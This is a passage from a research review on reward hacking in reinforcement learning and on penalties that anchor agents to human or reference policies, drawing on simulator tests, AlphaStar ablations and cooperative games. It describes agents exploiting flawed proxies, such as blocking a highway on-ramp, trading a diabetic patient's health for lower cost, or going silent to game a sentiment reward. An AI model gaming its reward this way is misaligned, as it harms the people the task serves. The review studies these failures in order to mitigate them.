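Even the right λ does not guarantee improvement. For every correlation between zero and one, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a small environment where some policy beats the anchor on both rewards, but the bound never rises above zero. A guarantee of doing no worse than the anchor is also of little use if the anchor plays poorly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to a weak reference policy limits performance, while lowering the penalty weight can bring the exploits back.

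The choice of chi-squared over KL matters most for behaviour that is very rare in the anchor. Suppose the agent spends half its time on an exploit that takes up a thousandth of the anchor's time. The reverse KL between the occupancy measures is 2.76 nats and √χ² is about 16. If the exploit takes up only a millionth of the anchor's time, the KL rises to 6.2 nats, while √χ² rises to 500.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows how KL regularization can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if a scoring bug is worth a million points and people trigger it once in 10^18 decisions, an agent that triggers it once in a thousand decisions gains 1,000 points on average for a KL of about 0.03 nats. The agent can otherwise behave exactly as before, with no improvement in true reward. With heavy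 tails there are always rarer and larger errors, so the agent can always find one that yields more points per nat of KL. The weakness remains when the KL compares occupancy measures. In the bug example √χ² is about a million, so a chi-squared penalty would discourage the exploit far more strongly.

### Why penalising actions cannot give the same guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on action probabilities cannot replace the occupancy penalty in such a theorem. The result holds for every f-divergence (a family that includes chi-squared and both directions of KL) and for any scaling of the penalty that increases with the divergence. For any such penalty, there is an environment where some policy has a better penalised score than the anchor but a lower true reward.

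The construction has four states. In the first two, the proxy and the true reward agree. Both are +1 in one state and −1 in the other, and the agent can never leave. These two states create the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. In the third state the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1, and in the fourth the signs are reversed. The agent's only real choice is when to move from the third state to the fourth, and it cannot move back.

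With a correlation of 0.5 and a discount of 0.999, the anchor leaves the third state with probability 0.001 per step, and the third and fourth states each account for 12.5% of its discounted visits. An agent that leaves with probability 0.002 differs from the anchor by only 0.0004 nats at each step in the third state, but its share of visits there falls to 8.3% and the fourth state's share rises to 16.7%. The true reward falls by 0.083, and the proxy rises by the same amount. For a reverse KL penalty on actions to outweigh the gain in proxy reward, λ would have to be more than 2,500, and larger still with a discount closer to one.

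In this example, the chi-squared penalty on the states visited is about 0.14, which exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083, so the change lowers the penalized objective. The penalty does not vanish as the discount factor approaches one, because the change alters how often the agent visits each state.

The impossibility result is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so a well-chosen action penalty may still work well in a particular game. The two kinds of penalty are identical if the agent makes only one decision. For KL, they are also identical in a deterministic environment where exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation meets these conditions, since the state is the words so far. Driving and most games do not, because there is usually more than one way to reach the same position, and other players or road users may act unpredictably.

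Occupancy penalties are harder to compute than action penalties. The network outputs action probabilities directly, but nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to estimate it, and in their experiments occupancy penalties based on this estimate outperformed action penalties. The theorem, however, applies to the true divergence. The estimate is probably least reliable for states that people rarely visit, where human examples are scarcest and the ratios that make up χ² are largest.

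### Clones that are too certain

All these results compare the agent with an anchor and take the anchor's probabilities as given. If the anchor is a clone, closeness to it is evidence of closeness to people only where the clone is accurate.

Rudner and colleagues trace the narrowing of a clone's bell curve away from the demonstrations to the way designers train it. The training maximises the probability of the recorded actions, which puts no direct constraint on the curve's width elsewhere, and in their experiments that width kept shrinking as training went on. They prove that the anchor's pull on the agent then grows without limit. The term responsible is

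(a − m)/σ²

where a is the agent's action, m is the anchor's average action and σ is the anchor's width. An anchor a tenth as wide therefore pulls 100 times as hard against the same disagreement, and the reward may hardly affect the update.

One experiment isolated the effect of the anchor's variance by fixing its average action at that of a policy with 60% of the best possible performance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the updates became extremely large, and returns were lower or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

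A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, prevented the collapse. Rewarding the clone for randomness during training did not, and neither did averaging several networks. On a simulated door-opening task, Rudner and colleagues gave several anchors the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own, and changed only the method for calculating the width. Agents trained with the Gaussian process's width reached nearly 100% success. Agents trained with widths from neural networks reached at most 20% and later got worse, even though those widths had a minimum value.

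The better anchor is slower. With 15,000 recorded steps, a pass of training on one task took 47 seconds instead of 12. The computation needed to evaluate the anchor grows with the square of the number of recorded steps, and large collections of human play contain far more than 15,000. Rudner and colleagues also say that learning from images needs more work.

These experiments also measured only success at the task, so they don't show whether the anchor prevents exploits. An anchor that widens away from the data restrains the agent less there. This is sensible if the anchor has no useful guidance, but it leaves the agent freest in places people never went, such as the CoastRunners lagoon.

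### Clones that are not certain enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an anchor with sensible uncertainty can allow actions that people never take. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the clone, having seen limited data, gives pressing it a probability of 0.005. The forward KL from people to the clone is about 0.005 nats, so the clone is excellent by the usual training measure. An agent that copies the clone exactly incurs no penalty, yet its reverse KL to people is infinite because it sometimes presses the button.

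Their main theorem makes this worse. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any explanation that fits the recordings, there is a rival in which people behave the same way until some new event occurs, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. The two make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it can separate them. The rival gets less weight only because its program needs extra bits to describe the event and the reward.

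If the extra description took 20 bits, the rival would have about a millionth of the original's weight. Once the event happens, an agent can follow the rival's reward-maximising policy for as long as it likes, for a total penalty of about 14 nats. Over 10,000 steps, that is 0.0014 nats per step. More recordings help only by increasing the complexity of the simplest events not yet seen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extraordinarily slowly. They give the comparison of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

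No one can build the ideal imitator, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers capped its total reverse KL to Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat cap, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply reliably scored 0.5 out of 1. Most of the penalty came in the first few turns, because after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence. In longer conversations with the same total cap, the agent was silent at least as often, even though the average penalty per word was lower.

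This supports the idea that an agent can take a one-time penalty to switch an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the policies with the highest reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires. It is also unclear whether the result carries over to the clones in driving and robotics. Clones that choose from a list of discrete actions may be closer to Mixtral, since they too leave some probability on actions people would never take. The Gaussian clones that Rudner and colleagues studied had the opposite fault.

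Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the human data assigns to it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and zero, the anchor gives it zero. As long as the true human policy is among the plausible explanations, the anchor never overestimates how likely people are to take an action. The reverse KL to the anchor is therefore at least as large as the reverse KL to the true human policy, so any limit on the first also holds for the second.

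The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. The requests become rarer over time, but in a very unfamiliar situation every action might have a probability of zero, so the agent could only ask, which is a problem for a car moving at speed. There is also no practical way yet to compute such an anchor. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations.

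## Controlled tests where the true goal is known

The theorems don't establish how well an ordinary penalty works in a particular environment. To measure this, researchers can write both the proxy and the true reward for a simulator. They train the agent on the proxy and then score its behaviour on the true reward, which the agent never receives. If the true reward is below the anchor's, the agent has exploited the proxy. Repeating the training with a penalty tests whether the anchor prevents this. Training another agent directly on the true reward shows roughly how much an agent could have improved on the anchor.

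### Three simulators and their exploits

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with known true rewards and wrote nine flawed proxies for those rewards. They varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could adjust its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and sometimes their behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. A penalty weight that stops one agent from exploiting a proxy may therefore be too low for a larger agent, which may find an exploit that earns more proxy reward.

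Laidlaw and colleagues tested anchors in three of these simulators. In one, the traffic simulator, cars merge from an on-ramp onto a highway. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours high average speed. An agent trained on the proxy stops one of the cars it controls on the ramp and leaves it there. The average speed rises because highway traffic no longer has to let anyone in, but the cars stuck on the ramp never finish their commutes.

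In the glucose simulator, the agent sets insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and the proxy prioritizes low treatment cost, so the agent can exploit the proxy by saving money at the expense of the patient's health. Pan and colleagues had done the reverse, using cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. The "true" reward in these experiments is only the one that the researchers chose to withhold.

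In the pandemic simulator, the agent raises, lowers or maintains the lockdown level during a simulated COVID-19 outbreak. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the terms of the proxy and true rewards. Both give infections a weight of 10 and include much smaller terms for lighter restrictions and gradual changes. The true reward also gives political cost a weight of 10. Without that term, the agent keeps strict lockdowns in place even when few people are infected.

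### How human the anchors are

All three anchors are behaviour clones, but only the pandemic one copies decisions people made. Its training data combines strategies governments used during the pandemic with others researchers wrote by hand. The traffic anchor copies the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that approximates how people follow the car in front. The glucose anchor copies an automatic controller that adjusts the dose based on the gap between measured and target glucose.

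These experiments therefore test anchoring to familiar, fairly safe behaviour, and applying the results to clones of individual people requires a further inference. Researchers can generate as much consistent data as they want from formulas and controllers, so clones of these may well be more accurate than clones of human drivers or players.

All the agents in these three simulators, including those trained without a penalty, started as copies of the anchor. Because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that unpenalised agents would exploit the proxy, their results don't indicate how common exploits are. The results do show that starting from a copy of the anchor is not enough to prevent an exploit.

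Starting from the reference policy can be enough to prevent reward hacking in a simpler environment. In one gridworld, where an agent moves between squares on a small board, a robot has to water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* found that agents starting from the reference policy did not exploit the sprinkler, so its experiments started them from random weights instead.

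### What the penalty prevented and what it cost

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each penalty at several weights, training five agents at each weight. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight for two of the penalties, along with three baselines. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
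| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented the damage in all three simulators, and agents trained with it did about as well as the anchor or better. Without the penalty, their loss was 25 times the anchor's in the traffic simulator and about eight times in the glucose simulator.

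The penalty was much less successful at letting agents improve. One measure of improvement is the agent's gain over the anchor divided by the gain from training on the true reward. For the KL penalty in traffic, this is (2.28 − 1.33)/(2.28 − 0.93), or about 70%. In the pandemic simulator it is less than 1%, and in glucose it is slightly negative. In those two cases, the clone would have done about as well without reinforcement learning.

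The chi-squared penalty on occupancy recovered 84% of the possible gain in the traffic test and 86% in the glucose test. For glucose, an action penalty strong enough to stop small dose changes from adding up apparently also prevented useful changes.

Anchoring worked less well in the pandemic simulator, where the chi-squared penalty recovered only 11% of the possible gain and the best penalty, a KL penalty on the states visited, recovered 21%. The agent trained on the true reward did far better than any anchored agent, so good policies are probably very different from what governments did. If so, an anchor strong enough to stop the exploit would also prevent most of the possible improvement.

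Training on the true reward does not guarantee the highest score, because reinforcement learning can fall short of the best policy. In the tomato gridworld, the chi-squared agent scored 9.17, while the agent trained on the true reward scored 8.54. Laidlaw and colleagues made the unusually good anchor in that test by training a policy on the true reward and then having it take a random action 10% of the time.

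Medians can also hide failures. A KL penalty on visited states gave a median of −1.34 thousand in traffic, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6 thousand, so at least one agent must have done very badly.

### Choosing the weight without the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best weight for each penalty. Liu and colleagues point out that this is infeasible in practice, when the true reward is unknown. The table therefore shows how well each penalty can perform with ideal tuning, and the results at other weights show how much its performance depends on that tuning.

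With the KL penalty on actions in traffic, a weight of 0.0001 gave a true reward of −45.72 thousand. Raising the weight to 0.00025 gave −1.33 thousand, the best result for that penalty. Higher weights reduced the reward slowly, to −1.73 thousand at 0.001 and −2.11 thousand at 0.01. Compared with the best weight, one 2.5 times too low lowered the reward by over 44 thousand, while one 40 times too high lowered it by less than one thousand. An unsure designer therefore has good reason to choose a high weight in this case, although at 0.01 the agent recovered only about 13% of the possible gain.

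In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 weights for the same penalty, the largest 20,000 times the smallest, and none gave a better result than the anchor. But a KL penalty on the states and actions visited beat the anchor at weights from 0.006 to 0.03. The agent scored −101.2 thousand at 0.003 and −127.3 thousand at 0.3, so weights that were too low or too high were harmful. In the pandemic simulator, a wider range of weights worked, and a KL penalty on the states visited beat the anchor at all seven weights from 0.012 to 1.2.

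A designer can calculate one penalty weight without knowing the true reward. This weight is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the anchor, and in theory it makes the chi-squared occupancy penalty safe for any positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards. At that weight, the agents scored −1.85 thousand in traffic and −12.20 in the pandemic simulator, both better than the anchor. But in the glucose test they scored −113.3 thousand, far worse than the anchor's −72.6 thousand.

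This does not contradict the theorem, since the discriminator only estimates the divergence and training may not have found the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also capped how much the discriminator could change the reward at each step, because training crashed without one. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, the cap may have weakened the penalty on the most unusual behaviour, where chi-squared is supposed to be strongest.

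Liu and colleagues found another weakness in the estimate. The original method updated the discriminator only a few times in each training round, and some agents still visited states that the anchor never reached. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced those visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, they detected no such visits, but they acknowledge the discriminator may have missed rare events.

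They also propose choosing the policy that does best under the worst true reward compatible with an assumed correlation r. If g is the gain in proxy reward over the anchor, in standard deviations, the worst-case gain in true reward is

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The term g² reduces the penalty because part of the agent's departure from the anchor produces the higher proxy reward, and the first term already accounts for that part's effect. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, the newer bound guarantees a gain of about 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 from the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. But both bounds become positive under the same condition, g > √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the newer one guarantees larger improvements but not in more cases.

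Liu and colleagues chose r by comparing worst-case scores, which does not require the true reward. Their agents had better worst-case scores than the original method's and were competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case scores are unsurprising because their method maximises them. Liu and colleagues note that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when the real correlation is unknown.

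### When no weight works

Better tuning helps only if a suitable weight exists. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. In each, they trained a safe policy in a version without the exploit, an exploiting policy on the proxy reward, and a good policy on the true reward. They then scored each policy by its proxy reward minus λ times its occupancy divergence from the safe policy, and checked whether any weight λ gave the good policy the highest score.

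Let G be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the safe policy and D its divergence from the safe policy. The good policy beats the safe one when

λ < G_good / D_good

If the exploit earns more proxy reward than the good policy and is further from the safe one, the good policy beats it when

λ > (G_exploit − G_good) / (D_exploit − D_good)

A weight can satisfy both conditions only if the exploit gains less proxy reward per unit of divergence than the good policy does. Suppose the good policy gains 2 points at a divergence of 1, and the exploit gains 10 at a divergence of 3. The weight would have to be both below 2 and above 4, which is impossible. If the exploit's divergence were 6, any weight between 1.6 and 2 would work. If the exploit gains more than the good policy without diverging more, no weight works.

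Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten training runs, two divergences, and two ways of turning the agents' estimates of each action's value into a policy. In a game called Rocks and Diamonds, diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks lose 1, but the agent can flip a switch that makes the proxy give 10 points for rocks. No suitable weight existed in any run of this game. A suitable weight existed in 40 to 100% of runs in a game where the exploit is to take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present, 0 to 60% in a box-moving game, and 0 to 30% in a version of the tomato game.

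This result probably differs from the earlier tomato result because the two studies used different anchors. Laidlaw and colleagues used a good policy with some random actions, so the agent did not have to move far from it to improve. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy that had learned in an environment without the exploit and transferred imperfectly.

The test ranks three fixed policies but doesn't train an agent with the penalty. A trained agent might find a fourth policy that avoids the exploit and improves on the safe policy, even if it is worse than the good one. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers constructed the policies. In the box-moving game, one construction gave 0% with both divergences, while the other gave 40% and 60%. None of the safe policies was a clone of human behaviour.

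Their alternative uses no anchor. Before the agent learns from a new experience, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower on the agent's learned estimate of future reward. In all seven tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the method needs initial data free of the exploit, and Opryshko and colleagues warn that it could fail on a game like CoastRunners, where the learned reward might treat hitting the same targets repeatedly as real progress. The tasks may also have been fairly easy for this approach, since freezing the initial reward model was enough in five of the seven.

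### Using the reference policy for comparison

Human feedback can distinguish good unfamiliar behaviour from bad, which a distance penalty cannot do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that trains an agent on the proxy reward without a penalty, then asks an evaluator to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. In traffic, for example, the evaluator might see one recording with a blocked on-ramp and another with ordinary merging. A neural network learns a correction to the proxy from these comparisons, a new agent trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

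When the evaluator disagrees with the proxy, the network could correct the proxy by raising the reward for the preferred behaviour or lowering the reward for the other one. The training loss favours lowering, so that the correction removes the incentive for the exploit without raising the reward for the reference policy's own mistakes. The loss also discourages changes where the proxy already agrees with the evaluator.

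In the same three simulators and a harder version of the tomato gridworld, the resulting agents outperformed their reference policies. They also outperformed agents trained on the original proxy with an occupancy penalty, even though the researchers had used the true reward to choose the penalty's type and weight. The method still matched or beat the alternatives with a random reference policy, which would be useless as an anchor.

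To isolate the effect of the penalty, the researchers kept the correction loss and reference policy the same but penalised the agent for departing from that policy between rounds of feedback. In every environment except traffic, this version needed more feedback to match the unpenalised one, probably because a penalised agent exploits the proxy less visibly, so the evaluator sees fewer examples of what needs correcting. Letting an agent exploit the proxy so that an evaluator can correct it is acceptable in a simulator, but would be dangerous with a real patient or on a real road.

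The feedback was also simulated, by a program that generated preferences from the true reward with some randomness. Each round used 361 comparisons for the traffic simulator, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. The researchers say collecting this many judgements from human experts would be prohibitively expensive. A person might also overlook harms that the program could measure directly, such as a gradual rise in health risk over thousands of insulin doses. Even with simulated feedback, performance eventually deteriorated when the researchers trained agents for longer on the corrected glucose reward.

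## Ablation experiments in StarCraft

Researchers deliberately gave agents a flawed reward in the traffic, insulin and lockdown simulators. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, instead had a reward that matched its designers' goal of winning, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The designers ran an ablation, which removes a component and measures what changes, and found that human data made the agent far stronger. There is only limited evidence on whether the data also kept it from using unfair or bizarre tactics.

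### How AlphaStar used human games

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^26 possible choices at each step, and an agent makes thousands of choices before it learns whether it has won.

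For example, if an agent that has learned to fight with ground units tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often. Training therefore discourages aircraft long before the agent can fly them well. Human games contain working examples of both strategies.

The team trained a policy to imitate 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, then fine-tuned it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. With imitation alone, the policy ranked above 84% of human players on Battle.net, the game's official online service.

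Reinforcement learning then started from the clone, with the KL penalty active throughout. The main agents also earned rewards for matching z, a statistic that records one human game's build order and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared in it. The network takes z as an input, so a single network can train on many human strategies. AlphaStar played human opponents without a z and chose its own strategy. After 44 days of training, it ranked above 99.8% of players.

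### What each part added

The ablation started with no human data and added one component at a time. The last column below gives the expected win rate for each rating gap on the usual Elo scale.

| Training | Elo | Expected win rate against the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | |
| Clone alone | 936 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone | 1,020 | 62% |
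| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 90% |
| The same, with z | 1,540 | 69% |

The penalty added 380 Elo points, a large gain. The standard Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−380/400)), gives an expected win rate of about 90% against the version without it. A normal-curve approximation given by Vinyals and colleagues puts it at about 83%.

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores zero and the game's built-in Very Easy bot scores 418. The agent trained without human data was better than the inactive bot but much weaker than the Very Easy bot. Starting from the clone solved that problem, but without the penalty, further training added only 84 points.

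DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), offers an explanation. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on those and abandons the rest, which then look even worse because the agent no longer practises them. The penalty keeps human strategies in use long enough for the agent to improve them. The ratings fit this skill-preservation argument for anchoring well, although they don't show which skills the unpenalised agent lost.

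The ablation was much smaller than the full project. It used one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and 10^10 training steps, which would take a little over two days at the full system's speed of about 50,000 steps a second. The ablation can't show whether the agent without human data would eventually have caught up, or whether the penalty would still have added 380 points after 44 days.

The experiments also added components cumulatively, so they did not test the penalty on an agent that starts from random behaviour, or z without the penalty. The test opponents came from AlphaStar's own training programme and included 17 agents trained to follow hand-picked strategies, such as an early cannon rush, and 40 early agents from the full league. The ratings therefore measure strength against opponents that had also trained with human data.

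### Superhuman options the agent seemed not to use

The ablation measured playing strength in Elo and, indirectly, exploration. It could not test whether anchoring to human demonstrations suppresses unfair tricks, because a win by such a trick raises Elo as much as any other win.

Only one remark in the AlphaStar paper bears directly on the other question. The interface let the agent target places outside the camera view more accurately than a human could and, unlike a human, select any group of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit these extra capabilities, "because of the human prior".

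Training on human data may have kept AlphaStar's control within human limits, since a clone of human players has little reason to choose actions people can't easily perform. But the paper's evidence is a statement by Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised the team and is a co-author. Wünsch found AlphaStar's control excellent and precise, but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He credits the limits placed on the agent and does not mention human data. Those limits, which included a restricted camera view and a cap of 22 actions in any five seconds, may explain what he observed.

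The paper does not report how many off-camera selections agents made when trained with and without the penalty, which would have been a direct test. It does report that raising the action cap made the agent weaker, possibly because the agent refined its control of individual units during training instead of learning varied strategies. If so, the anchor did not stop the agent from pursuing fast unit control once the cap allowed more of it.

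The form of the penalty is another reason for doubt. Vinyals and colleagues call it distillation, which usually means forward KL, and forward KL does little to discourage occasional new actions.

AlphaStar did not end up playing like a typical human. In DeepMind's announcement, the professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called its gameplay "unimaginably unusual" and its strategies entirely its own, which he attributed to training in a league of competing agents. Another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, also saw strategies that differed from those of human players, though he could still spot weaknesses. Unusual strategies that win fairly are legitimate, so this difference is not a flaw, but it shows that a penalty worth 380 Elo points still allowed plenty of behaviour that people had not shown.

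### Weaknesses the anchor did not remove

An agent trained in self-play can also learn to beat only the opponents it trains against. To counter this, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents called exploiters to find strategies that beat the main agents. The exploiters started as copies of the human clone, and the team regularly reset them to it. The exploiters still found weaknesses in the main agents, which were also anchored to human play.

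In the reduced setting, adding exploiters that targeted the main agents raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693. Also adding exploiters that looked for weaknesses across the whole league raised it to 1,824. The main agents already had every form of human data, so training against exploiters fixed weaknesses that the human data had left, for a gain of almost 300 points.

Han and colleagues ran into a related problem with TStarBot-X, which they trained with far less computing power. They cloned a policy from 309,571 replays of Zerg against Zerg, then copied AlphaStar's league, including its penalty for diverging from the clone and its rewards for following z. They applied the penalty only during the first four minutes of each match. Within five days, nearly all the agents were building the same five kinds of unit, and the other units that people use had disappeared.

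Their solution was to fine-tune the clone on six sets of human replays, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and use the six resulting policies as starting points for new exploiters. Each exploiter had a stronger penalty than the other agents, tying it to its own specialised clone. Agents in the new league built a much wider range of units, but Han and colleagues had also changed other parts of the league, so the specialised clones may account for only part of this increase. The main agent later won nine of ten games against two master-level players.

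In TStarBot-X, closer imitation appeared to slow learning. The agent's build orders drifted away from the human ones during reinforcement learning, despite the penalty and a reward for following the human orders that was active a quarter of the time. When the researchers kept the z rewards on all the time for two days, the drift nearly stopped, but the agent improved much more slowly. They went back to the weaker setting. The two-day run also used a different method of choosing opponents, so the change in rewards may not fully explain these results.

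Some of the agent's habits reflected its training opponents more than human play. For a while, whenever an opponent walled off its own base, the agent built anti-air defences before seeing any aircraft, because a strong exploiter in the league was using a wall followed by an air attack. Han and colleagues also found gaps in AlphaStar, which used only four kinds of unit in its published Zerg-against-Zerg games and lost one game after ignoring an enemy worker that had hidden in its territory to prepare an attack.

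### Superhuman play without human data

Human data was nearly indispensable in the AlphaStar ablation, but other agents have mastered hard competitive games without it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by self-play, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it learned faster than its predecessor, which began with human games. OpenAI Five beat a professional team at Dota 2, a complex team battle game, without demonstrations. However, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) points out that the agent trained on detailed hand-designed rewards, and Vinyals and colleagues add that it played a simplified version of the game and relied on hard-coded routines for some tasks.

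AI took longer to master Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained an agent from scratch for a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training used regularisation, which weakened over time, but no human policy.

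Straka and colleagues trained an agent to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game much simpler than StarCraft, starting from random behaviour and using a reward based only on whether it won or lost. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and won 189 of 256 games against a player the community regards as the best ever.

A random agent in Generals.io almost never captures the enemy base, so learning the game poses an exploration problem like AlphaStar's. Straka and colleagues solved it by starting the two bases a few squares apart and moving them farther apart as the agent improved. They also tried keeping the agent close to several simple rule-based policies in place of the usual bonus for randomness, and saw no improvement.

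The new agent won 22 of 23 games against the strongest earlier learned agent, which had started from a clone of expert players. According to *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), which describes the earlier agent, the clone could beat mediocre players but was narrow and easy to exploit. The match doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the new agent also had a different network and a far faster simulator.

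These results make it unlikely that strong play in competitive games generally requires a human anchor. An agent needs some first useful strategies, and human games are one of several ways to provide them. The alternatives may be especially hard to build for StarCraft. The games are also all zero-sum, so a strong enough agent can win without sharing its opponents' conventions. That is not true of games such as Hanabi or Diplomacy, where success depends on cooperating with people.

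### StarCraft work in 2026

*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) describes a way to play StarCraft II without replays or reinforcement learning. Huang and Xiao gave AI coding agents a description of the game, access to its raw interface and an empty file, and let them write and test their own programs. GPT-6 Astra produced three programs that won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats. The programs never played against people. The coding models' training data presumably included a great deal about StarCraft, so the programs may still have drawn on human knowledge.

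Few groups could repeat the AlphaStar ablation. Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) say in *Two-Bridge* that most researchers still lack the computing power to reproduce such systems. Their own benchmark removes resource gathering, base building and hidden information, leaving a small group of soldiers that must either reach a beacon or defeat the enemy. The reward includes points for moving closer to either goal. In pilot runs, many apparent successes came from "degenerate or incidental behaviors". A human anchor might help in this kind of setting, but the agents were trained without demonstrations.

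AlphaStar's method is still used for other games. Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026), in *Faynt*, trained agents for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee on about 840,000 human replays, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised policy. In a later run they cut the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.003. Reinforcement learning covered only matches between two copies of one character, yet the smaller agent won 240 of 244 games across the characters its opponents supported. The penalty may have preserved skills the agent was no longer practising, though starting from the supervised policy might have been enough to preserve them.

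The Melee agents also react without added delay, because the designers wanted the strongest possible play. Their opponents in those 244 games reacted after 21 or 24 frames, about a third of a second or more. This advantage came from the interface, and human replays and a human anchor did not remove it. Janati and colleagues have not measured how much it contributed to the wins.

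## Trials with human players in Diplomacy, Hanabi, chess and Go

In games that require cooperation with people, an agent trained by self-play may learn to cooperate very well with copies of itself, using conventions that nobody else follows. More self-play cannot solve this problem, which does not arise in purely competitive games.

### Why self-play is not enough when players must cooperate

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play can in principle find an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Every equilibrium of such a game has the same value, and an equilibrium policy earns at least that value on average against any opponent. In a balanced game, an agent playing an equilibrium policy therefore doesn't lose on average, however its human opponent plays.

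This guarantee doesn't hold in cooperative games. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both score 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing left and both choosing right are equilibria. If self-play settles on left, the agent scores 1 in every game with its copies and 0 with people who have settled on right. Longer training doesn't help, because nothing in the rules or the score indicates which option people chose. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since agents that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

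In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches that player's move. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to guess from the board who will attack and who will help.

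In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data, for both a two-player version and the full game. In the two-player version, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against five leading human players, including the one ranked first on a popular Diplomacy site. Although DORA was clearly stronger than the best human players, it had only approximated an equilibrium, since a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of their games against each other.

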